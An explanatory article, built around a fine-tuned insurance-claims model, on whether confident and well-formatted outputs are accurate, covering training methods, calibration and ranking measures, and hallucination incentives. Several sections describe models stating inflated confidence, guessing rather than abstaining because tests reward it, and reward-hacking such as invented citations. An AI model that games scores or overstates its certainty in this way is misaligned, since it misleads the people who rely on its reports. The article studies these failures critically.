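# Are a fine-tuned model's most confident and best-formatted outputs also its most accurate?

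## What confidence, format and accuracy mean for a model's output

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a narrower task or a preferred way of answering. It can turn a general language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a token), into a tool for one job. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes such a model to read household claims and decide whether the policy covers them. A customer reports water damage from a burst pipe. A plumber's letter in the file mentions that the pipe had leaked for months, and the policy excludes gradual leaks. The model returns this:

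```
{
  "verdict": "covered",
  "reason": "The policy insures sudden escape of water, and the pipe burst on 3 March.",
  "confidence": 0.97
}
```

The output is in JSON, a plain-text format with named fields that other software can read. Every field is present, the reason reads well, and the confidence is close to 1, but the verdict is wrong. Whether the insurer should still trust outputs like this one more than badly formatted ones with a confidence of 0.60 depends partly on how the model learned to write each part.

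### Three forms of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example inputs paired with outputs to imitate. Here, the examples are a few thousand old claims, each paired with a handler's decision written as JSON. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the example output more probable, given the tokens before it. It treats braces and field names the same way as the verdict. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes SFT as the stage that teaches formatting and the basics of following instructions.

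In preference tuning, people, or a model standing in for them, choose the better of two answers to the same input. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Lambert associates this stage largely with style. In *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, Türkoğlu (2026) cautions that matching people's preferences does not establish truthfulness.

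Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces the reward model with a program that checks the output. It suits tasks such as mathematics, where the program can compare the final answer with a known one. For the insurer, the program would compare the verdict field with the decision that finally stood and reward a match. It would not check the reason or the confidence figure unless the developers added tests for them. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, describes the three kinds of training as lessons in form, taste and judgment.

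### Classifiers, generators and the verdict

The verdict is the part of an output that someone can mark right or wrong, such as a label, a number or a field value. A classifier returns only a verdict, chosen from a fixed list, while a generator writes text that contains the verdict.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, built three versions of the same 400-million-parameter model to sort users' prompts into safe and unsafe. The first used a small added layer, the classification head, to turn the model's internal state into two scores, and the higher score gave the label. The second answered with a single word. The third wrote the word and then a one-sentence reason.

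Because a model generates from left to right, a reason that follows the verdict comes too late to change it. The insurer's JSON also puts "verdict" before "reason", so the model had already written its decision when it produced the sentence about sudden escape of water. Training the model to write reasons did raise accuracy by 4.0 percentage points when the team trained only a small set of added weights, while a content-free sentence of the same length gave no gain. But that gain is an average over a test set, so it doesn't show that the reason given for any one verdict is sound.

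It also needs to be clear what a confidence figure refers to. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked language models to judge, yes or no, whether a given program was correct, and distinguished the correctness of the program from the correctness of the model's verdict. If a model rejects a faulty program, its verdict is correct. Likewise, 0.97 beside "not covered" should mean a 97% chance that the verdict is right, not a 97% chance that the claim is payable.

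### Four sources of a confidence figure

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) defines a confidence score as a number, computed from a model's input and output, that describes the model's assessment of its output's quality. Researchers obtain these scores in four main ways, and *Confidence over Time* (2026) groups the methods similarly.

**Token-probability confidence.** At every step a language model assigns a probability to each token it could write next. If the verdict is a single word, the probability of that word can serve as the confidence, and Campos and colleagues use the model's Yes or No in this way. For an answer of several tokens, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean:

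$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln \ell_i\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens and *ℓᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th token given everything before it. With structured output, the average depends heavily on which tokens it includes. Say the claims model writes 40 tokens, with a probability of 0.999 for each of the 39 tokens that make up braces, field names and stock phrases, and 0.55 for the verdict. The mean over the whole object is 0.98, even though the verdict's probability is only slightly above one half.

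**Self-reported confidence**, also called verbalized confidence, is the confidence a model outputs when prompted for it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) divides it into explicit numbers and hedging language. In *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025), the researchers give the model a text and one candidate label, prompt it several times for a number from 0 to 100, and average the replies. The 0.97 in the insurer's JSON is also a self-report. The model produced those digits by predicting tokens, as it did the word "covered", and they need not match the probability of the verdict. If the handlers' example outputs all had figures above 0.9, SFT would have trained the model to write figures in that range.

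**Sampling agreement** measures how often a model gives the same answer across repeated runs, which can differ because text generation is random. If the insurer runs the same claim ten times and gets "covered" eight times and "not covered" twice, the agreement is 0.8. Agreement is harder to measure for free text, because two answers can be worded differently but mean the same thing. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, drew ten answers per question and measured how much they differed in meaning, which took about ten times as much computation as a single answer. Agreement doesn't reveal errors that a model repeats on every run, so a model that overlooks the plumber's letter every time still scores 1.0.

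**Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally to produce each token. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe trained on the hidden state recorded after the model has read a programming task but before it has written any code. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts whether the code will pass its tests. On tasks held back from training, it ranked a passing case above a failing one about 88% of the time, compared with 66% for a predictor that used only the length of the prompt. What a probe measures depends on its labels. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether sampled answers would disagree, not whether the answer was right.

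Access to a model limits which confidence methods a user can choose. Of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares, 11 use only the model's output, and the other 16 need token probabilities or hidden states. An insurer that rents its model from a vendor may have only self-reports and sampling to work with. This limit matters because Ghosh and colleagues found that the signals are not interchangeable.

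### Format validity, polish and accuracy

Format validity means that an output parses and obeys the required structure, whether or not its content is accurate. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) distinguishes between stray text around the JSON, broken syntax, and violations of the schema, which specifies the fields and what each may contain. An output can have more than one of these problems, so removing the stray text may reveal another, such as a field that exceeds its length limit.

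The structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can enforce validity. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes how they turn the schema into a grammar and block, at each step, any token that would break it. The grammar doesn't check whether a permitted value is true, so if the verdict field allows "covered" and "not covered", it accepts either one.

A model's output can be valid far more often than it is correct. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best score for correct field values was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. Alderete and colleagues' generators wrote a malformed verdict less than 0.07% of the time, but their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares right in each class) was about 79% to 83%. Conversely, *VAREX* (2026), a test of data extraction from documents, found small models whose output broke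 the required structure but often contained the right values.

Polish is presentation that makes an answer look good to a reader, such as headings, bold text, length and an assured tone. Software can check whether the format is valid and return a yes or no, whereas polish comes in degrees and influences the reader. In the burst-pipe output, the braces and field names make the object valid, and the fluent reason with its exact date is polish. Judging accuracy requires comparing the output with the correct decision, which must come from outside the output.

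A model can give more polished answers than another and still be much less accurate. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of a model on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. The chat-trained copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths-trained copy solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o, used as an automated judge, preferred the chat-trained copy's answers in 84.4% of comparisons.

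### Does accuracy rise with the sorting?

One wrong answer at 0.97 settles little, because a model whose figures are exactly right will still be wrong on three in every hundred such claims. The question concerns many outputs at once: when someone sorts them by confidence or by format quality, does accuracy rise with the sorting? The insurer could take 1,000 claims with known correct decisions, sort the model's outputs by confidence, cut the list into ten groups of 100 and count the right verdicts in each. If the counts climb from 60 in the lowest group to 98 in the highest, the figure is useful for choosing which claims a person should check. If every group has about 85, the figure is useless for that purpose, however respectable the overall accuracy. (Whether outputs marked 0.97 are right 97% of the time is a separate matter, calibration; the sorting tests discrimination.)

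Format validity sorts outputs into only two groups, pass and fail. If a vendor's schema mode makes every output pass, validity can't be used to rank them. Polish allows a finer ranking, but someone has to choose which features to count or whom to ask for ratings.

Accuracy could well rise with confidence and formatting because some inputs are easy. A stolen bicycle with a receipt and a police report resembles hundreds of training examples, so the model is likely to produce a clean object, a high probability and the right verdict. Three letters that contradict each other may lead to a malformed object, a low probability and a wrong verdict. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes recognizing hard questions from telling right and wrong answers to the same question apart. A confidence signal can succeed across different questions merely by doing the first.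 Campos and colleagues found that their predictors of program correctness carried over to new benchmarks largely by picking out problems the model tended to fail, and had limited ability to rank rival solutions to one problem. Recognizing difficulty is enough for an insurer that wants to send difficult claims to staff, but it won't help to choose between two answers to the burst-pipe claim.

The scoring rule can also create a link between format and accuracy. Alderete and colleagues count a malformed verdict as wrong, which is common and sensible. Outputs that fail the format check therefore have an accuracy of zero, even if a person could read the right decision in them.

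Models, however, learn format easily. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during its original training on large text collections, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on maths and multi-step reasoning questions. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 fine-tuning examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a theoretical reason: a fixed format contains little information, so a model can learn it from a few examples, while a skill contains much more. An insurer that stops fine-tuning early could therefore get a model that writes correctly formatted JSON but handles policy exclusions poorly.

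A model can learn form from incorrect examples. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, planted errors in worked solutions to school maths problems, left the layout intact, and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on them. The model solved 13.80% of test problems in at least one of two attempts when every training solution was corrupted, against 43.61% when the solutions were clean. RLVR then raised both figures to about 60%. After SFT on only eight three-line sums with false answers, RLVR reached 69.30%, compared with 35.00% without any SFT. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly supplied the form and RLVR the skill. They used one small model and one dataset, so this division may be less clear with other models or data.

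Lambert thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong as a general account, because reinforcement learning on maths problems can raise scores across a range of reasoning tests. Format and skill can also interfere with each other. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that, on one task, training with plain-text answers raised accuracy by 66 points, while training on the same examples inside a JSON field lowered it by 1.3 points. But the insurer's worry depends only on the narrower claim that a model can learn the form before the skill or without it, and the evidence from both Raghavendra and Misra supports that claim.

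Fine-tuning can also make a model more confident but less accurate. *Confident in a Confidence Score* describes a model that, before fine-tuning, answered correctly that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. One possible cause of such false statements is training on examples that go beyond what the model knows. When Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, restricted the example answers to knowledge the original model already had, the fine-tuned models made fewer false factual claims. The insurer's archive may have a similar problem. If handlers decided some old claims after phone calls that the files don't mention, SFT on those decisions trains the model to write a firm verdict where the documents do not support one.

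## The mathematics of confidence scores and what training rewards

Two fine-tuned models can be equally accurate even if only one gives higher confidence scores to its better answers. The usual measures of confidence can rank the two models in opposite orders, so readers need to know which measure a study used.

Suppose the insurer tests two models on the same 1,000 claims and each gets 700 verdicts right. Model A gives every verdict a confidence score of 0.70. Model B gives 0.95 to 500 verdicts, of which 450 are right, and 0.85 to the other 500, of which 250 are right. Model A's score matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help staff choose which claims to check. Model B's scores are too high in both groups, but they separate the verdicts that are 90% accurate from those that are 50% accurate.

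In the formulas below, *N* is the number of outputs, *cᵢ* is the confidence attached to output *i*, and *zᵢ* is 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Measures that depend on the size of the figures

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator groups outputs with similar confidence into bins, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs *n_b*:

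$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Model A fills a single bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Model B fills two, and its ECE is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.85| = 0.20. ECE therefore rates Model A's useless figures above Model B's useful ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always gives an ECE of zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes stranger cases. If a model always reports 0% confidence, its ECE is 0 when every answer is wrong and the worst possible when every answer is right.

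ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For example, one group of outputs might have confidence 0.82 and accuracy 72%, and another group of the same size might have confidence 0.88 and accuracy 98%. In separate bins, they give an ECE of 0.10, but in a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the two errors cancel and the ECE is 0. In practice, Ghosh and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.050 for their probe with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

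The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Model A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Model B scores 0.2325, so it loses again. The reason becomes visible in a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 and that weather forecasters use. Write *ā* for overall accuracy, here 0.70:

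$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a calibration error like ECE, but with the gap in each bin squared. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. The equation is exact when all outputs in a bin share the same confidence and approximate otherwise. Model A has no reliability error and no resolution, so its score is 0.21. Model B's score is 0.0625 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.2325. This is worse than Model A's because Model B's exaggerated confidence adds more to the score than its resolution subtracts.

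Resolution only partly answers the insurer's question. It measures how much accuracy differs across confidence levels, but because the differences are squared, it doesn't show whether the more confident outputs are the more accurate ones. If Model B had assigned 0.95 confidence to its less accurate half and 0.85 to its more accurate half, its resolution would still be 0.04.

### Measures that depend on the order

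AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Every pair of a right and a wrong output ties under Model A, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B has 700 × 300 = 210,000 such pairs. The right output has the higher confidence score in 450 × 250 = 112,500 of them, and the two tie in 85,000. Each tie counts as half, so Model B's AUROC is (112,500 + 42,500) / 210,000, or about 0.74.

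AUROC averages over the whole ranked list, so it can be high even when the most confident outputs are wrong. If a list has 20 wrong verdicts at the top, then all 700 right ones, then the remaining 280 wrong ones, the AUROC is 0.93, yet the most confident 2% of outputs are all wrong. Those 20 errors would matter a great deal to an insurer that automatically pays claims above some confidence level.

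The most direct measure is therefore accuracy within the most confident slice. Sort the outputs by confidence, keep the top share *q* (call that set *S_q*), and count:

$$\text{accuracy}(q) = \frac{1}{|S_q|}\sum_{i \in S_q} z_i$$

Accuracy in the top half is 90% for Model B. Under Model A, any 500 claims are as good a choice as any others, so the expected accuracy is 70%, the same as for the whole set. The drawback of this measure is that someone has to choose *q*, and a model can do well when *q* is one half but badly when it is one twentieth.

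The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) covers every possible slice. Following the definition in *Confident in a Confidence Score*, an evaluator discards outputs one at a time, starting with the least confident, and plots the average quality of what remains. The area under that curve goes into the formula beside the areas for random discarding and for an ideal order that discards the worst outputs first:

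$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Across the full range of discard rates, Model B's areas are 0.839, 0.700 and 0.950, which gives a PRR of 0.56. Model A's PRR is 0. The list with 20 confident errors at the top gets 0.63, which is much less favorable than its AUROC because the outputs discarded last count most often in the average. PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation, which is one reason the researchers preferred it to ECE. They call the result "calibration", but in the terms used here it is discrimination, because a model can have a PRR of 1 even if its confidence scores are far too high.

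The order measures don't require a probability, so an evaluator can replace *c* with a one-to-five polish rating, or with a score of 1 if the output parses and 0 if it doesn't, and compute an AUROC. ECE and the Brier score would make no sense for a polish rating because it isn't a probability. If all 1,000 outputs parse, every pair ties and format validity has an AUROC of 0.5. The valid-but-wrong rate, the share of all outputs that pass the format check with a wrong verdict, then equals the error rate, 30%.

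### Rescaling repairs calibration and leaves the order alone

Let *g* be any strictly increasing function, so that *g(cᵢ)* > *g(cⱼ)* exactly when *cᵢ* > *cⱼ*. Replacing every confidence score *c* with *g(c)* can change the scores but preserves their order, including ties. AUROC, PRR and slice accuracy depend on the scores only through their order, so they stay the same.

If the insurer recalibrates Model B by replacing its 0.95 with 0.90 and its 0.85 with 0.50, each figure matches the accuracy of its group. ECE and reliability fall to 0, and the Brier score falls to 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17, which is now lower than Model A's. Staff would still review the same claims, because the figures keep their order. But the confident-error rate depends on the figures themselves. With the level set at 0.80, it drops from 30% of all outputs to 5%, even though no verdict has changed.

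| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model B rescaled | Does it show whether the confident outputs are the accurate ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | No |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2325 | 0.17 | No, it mixes calibration, order and accuracy |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Partly, it has no direction |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Yes, averaged over all pairs |
| PRR | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Yes, averaged over all slices |
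| Accuracy of the most confident half | 70% | 90% | 90% | Yes, for that slice |
| Confident-error rate above 0.80 | 0% | 30% | 5% | No, it counts errors above a level |

Rescaling can't help Model A, because its single figure can only become another single figure. It also can't calibrate a model whose 0.85 group is more accurate than its 0.95 group, since the correction would have to reverse their order. The function has to be *strictly* increasing, because replacing all of Model B's figures with 0.70 would also bring its ECE to 0 but would turn it into Model A. A vendor that reports only a low ECE may have done this.

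Something like this contrast appears in real models. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 questions where all three were available, with overall accuracy at 28%. Self-reports on a five-label scale had the best ECE, 0.037 against 0.070 for sampling agreement. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The self-reports did well on ECE mostly by staying near the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten model and question-set combinations, the recalibrated self-report never went above 0.50. These models had at most seven billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones, but at any size a score that stays near the overall accuracy can have a low ECE and little resolution.

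### What each form of training rewards

Whether a model ends up more like A or more like B depends in part on what its training paid for. In supervised fine-tuning, as in the original training on large text collections (pretraining), the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that among claims the model can't tell apart, handlers decided a fraction *p* as "covered". If the model gives "covered" the probability *c*, its average loss is

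$$-p\ln c - (1-p)\ln(1-c)$$

and this is lowest at *c = p*. So the loss favours token probabilities that match frequencies in the examples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general version. Take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If their total probability under the model differs from their real share of the data, then scaling them all up or down slightly would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

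This guarantee is weak for a fine-tuned model. It concerns the frequencies of the handlers' decisions, including the wrong ones. A model that trains many times on a few thousand claims can also memorise them. The loss is then lowest when the model gives every recorded verdict a probability near 1, regardless of the effect on its predictions for new claims. The guarantee also applies only to token probabilities, not to the digits that the model writes in the "confidence" field.

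In its basic form, RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If the verdict has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p* whatever confidence *c* the model states, so the reward doesn't push *c* towards *p* or away from it. Preference tuning may be worse, because if raters choose the more confident of two answers without checking either, the reward rises with *c* regardless of *p*.

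Paying for confidence directly is easy to get wrong. Suppose a developer pays *c* for a right verdict and charges *c* for a wrong one, which sounds fair. The expected reward is *pc* − (1 − *p*)*c* = *c*(2*p* − 1), so whenever *p* is above one half, the best figure to state is 1. What the developer needs is a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which the highest expected score comes from stating the true probability. The Brier score is such a rule. For fixed *p*,

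$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-z)^2\right] = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term is out of the model's control once it has chosen its verdict, and the first is zero only at *c = p*. But a Brier penalty alone would be a bad reward, because a verdict that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, costs nothing. The model could do perfectly by giving hopeless answers and admitting it. RLCR, one of the training methods that Wang and colleagues study, therefore adds the ordinary reward for being right:

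$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest at *c = p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, a more accurate verdict also raises the expected reward. For a claim with *p* = 0.70, stating 0.70 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 0.97 gives 0.417. If the model can find a verdict with *p* = 0.90, stating 0.90 gives an average of 0.81.

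Averaged over many claims, this reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. Model A's reward is 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49, Model B's is 0.4675, and the rescaled Model B's is 0.53. The rescaled Model B's extra 0.04 over Model A is the resolution. In theory, then, the reward is higher when a model tells good verdicts from bad ones, as well as when it gets the average right.

Training may not reach that optimum. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the model's own sampled outputs, so a confidence figure it almost never writes receives almost no feedback. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model that chooses from a fixed list of figures, training's pull on each figure is proportional to how often the model already picks it. Suppose the true probability is 0.50 and the model writes 0.95 in 99 samples out of 100 and 0.50 in the other. The pull towards 0.50 is then about 25 times weaker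 than if the model wrote the two equally often (0.002 compared with 0.051). This fits their training run with this reward, in which ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

So far the model has had to give a verdict on every claim. The insurer could also allow a third answer, "refer to handler", for claims the documents don't settle. Kalai and three co-authors (three of the four were then at OpenAI) argue that the field's scoring methods discourage models from giving this kind of answer, and that this helps explain why language models keep producing confident falsehoods, or hallucinations.

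Their argument starts in pretraining, where they show that some errors are to be expected even from flawless data. They turn a text generator into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid according to the probability the generator gives them, and prove that

$$\text{generation error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classification error rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* is the miscalibration that pretraining tends to remove. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small. A birthday that never appears in the training data follows no pattern, so the classifier can do little better than guess and the bound is high. Spelling doesn't have this problem because it follows regular patterns. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data,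 a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, and the second half of the argument explains why it often doesn't. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the research, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, and if it declines to answer, it has none. The same reasoning applies to any question with a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which earns the point. At least one answer must then have a positive chance of being right, so abstaining is never the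 best choice.

The remedy is arithmetic too. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining scores 0, then a guess has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2; its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version in *Nature*.) If the insurer's reward program gives 1 for the recorded verdict and 0 otherwise, and the archive holds only "covered" and "not covered", "refer to handler" will never score and training will remove it. If the program instead deducts 3 for a wrong verdict and gives 0 for a referral, the model scores best by referring any claim on which its chance of being right is below 75%.

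Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the test question itself, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstain when they are. Of the ten influential tests they examined from leaderboards in mid-2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors may get 5 or 6.

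### The SimpleQA comparison and the limits of the argument

Kalai and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an automated grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and roughly 3% of the questions are faulty. OpenAI's 2025 article compared gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini. For the journal version, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini, first with the plain questions and then with an added line telling the model that only correct answers earn credit.

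| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 article | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| 2025 article | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2026, plain question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026, plain question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026, guessing encouraged | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| 2026, guessing encouraged | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

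o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini in both comparisons, but it makes roughly three to four times as many errors. With the 2026 figures, a penalty of only 0.09 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. Among the questions each model chose to answer, GPT-5-mini was right 43% of the time and o4-mini 21%.

The last two rows show that when the instructions encouraged guessing, GPT-5-mini answered about an additional 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. This implies that it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had answered. The estimate is rough because the new instructions may also have changed some of its other answers. Whether the model chose to answer was therefore a usable signal of its confidence, but plain accuracy scoring counted declining to answer as a fault.

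The comparison between the two models is weak evidence that scoring *causes* confident errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, and successive models differ in much besides their willingness to abstain. OpenAI also released the newer model despite its lower accuracy on this test, so a developer can resist leaderboard pressure. Changing the instructions is a better-controlled test because the weights stay the same, but it shows how a finished model responds to a rule, not how the model acquired its default behaviour.

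A further experiment in the 2026 paper tests the incentive on developers by adding a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, with GPT-5 dropping from 0.49 to 0.42. With one point off for each error, the same safeguard raised GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty, including zero (where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining). Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even though the question included the penalty, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. The experiment shows clearly that a developer who watches only accuracy would reject a method that cuts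 errors, but it doesn't show that developers in fact choose this way.

The causal step remains an inference. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the first version, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both inability and incentive as causes but doesn't separate them empirically. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions that asked for sources, some obscure and some nonexistent. Models with later training invented far more citations than base models, but the increase was not concentrated where the incentive account predicted, and plain instruction-following could explain the results. Naboulsi concludes that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The runs with a Brier reward come fairly close to that, although they concern stated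 confidence, not abstention.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either, as Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, said in remarks reported by IBM Think. For the insurer, each referral takes up a handler's time, so the right penalty depends on how much a wrong payment costs compared with a manual review. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely include such a threshold in their questions.

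The argument also explains less about stated confidence than its wording suggests. Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing over not answering, but it doesn't reward stating a confidence of 0.97 rather than 0.40 for the same guess. If the grader accepts both, the expected score is *p*, the probability that the guess is correct, in either case. When an insurer's schema allows only "covered" and "not covered", the model already has to guess.

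## How to run the check on a fine-tuned model

A model's training can give reasons to distrust its confidence figures, but an insurer can only find out whether its model's confident, tidy outputs are the accurate ones by marking a sample. Published guidance helps little. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) came closest to the check the insurer needs in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. On each of five benchmarks, they ran small open models on the same 500 items under five prompt wordings, and recorded accuracy, token-probability confidence and self-reported confidence. The insurer can copy that design but has to add a format score and run the pre-fine-tuning model too.

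### Run both models on claims they have not seen

The test claims should resemble the ones the model will handle but not appear in the training data. The insurer could use every claim that arrived in the months after its training archive ends, including those with bad scans and contradictory letters. Some claims are nearly identical, such as those from fifty neighbours reporting the same flood. If any of these are in the training archive, the rest should stay out of the test.

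Each claim also needs a correct decision from a source more reliable than one handler's first opinion, such as two senior handlers who agree or the decision that stood after appeal. The insurer should separately count claims whose decisions depend on information outside the file, such as a phone call.

The insurer then runs the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and the fine-tuned model on the same claims. Without the base model's results, the insurer can't tell whether fine-tuning weakened the link between confidence and accuracy or the link was always weak. The base model may need a few example outputs in its prompt to produce JSON. The fine-tuned model should get exactly the prompt it will have in use.

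A quick first check is to compare mean confidence on right and wrong outputs. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports a mean of 0.78 on right outputs and 0.66 on wrong ones for a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model that predicts users' next "like". That gap is a good sign, but the two means don't show how accurate the most confident outputs are, and an insurer would pay claims based on those outputs without review.

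### Record at least two confidence signals

With only one signal, a poor result might come from the signal and not the model. The probability of the verdict and the model's stated confidence take the least computation to collect, and sampling agreement is worth adding if the insurer can run the model ten times per claim. Kim and Kang's basic rule for comparing signals, in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), is that the token probability, the stated confidence and the right-or-wrong mark must all refer to the same answer, the one the model gave.

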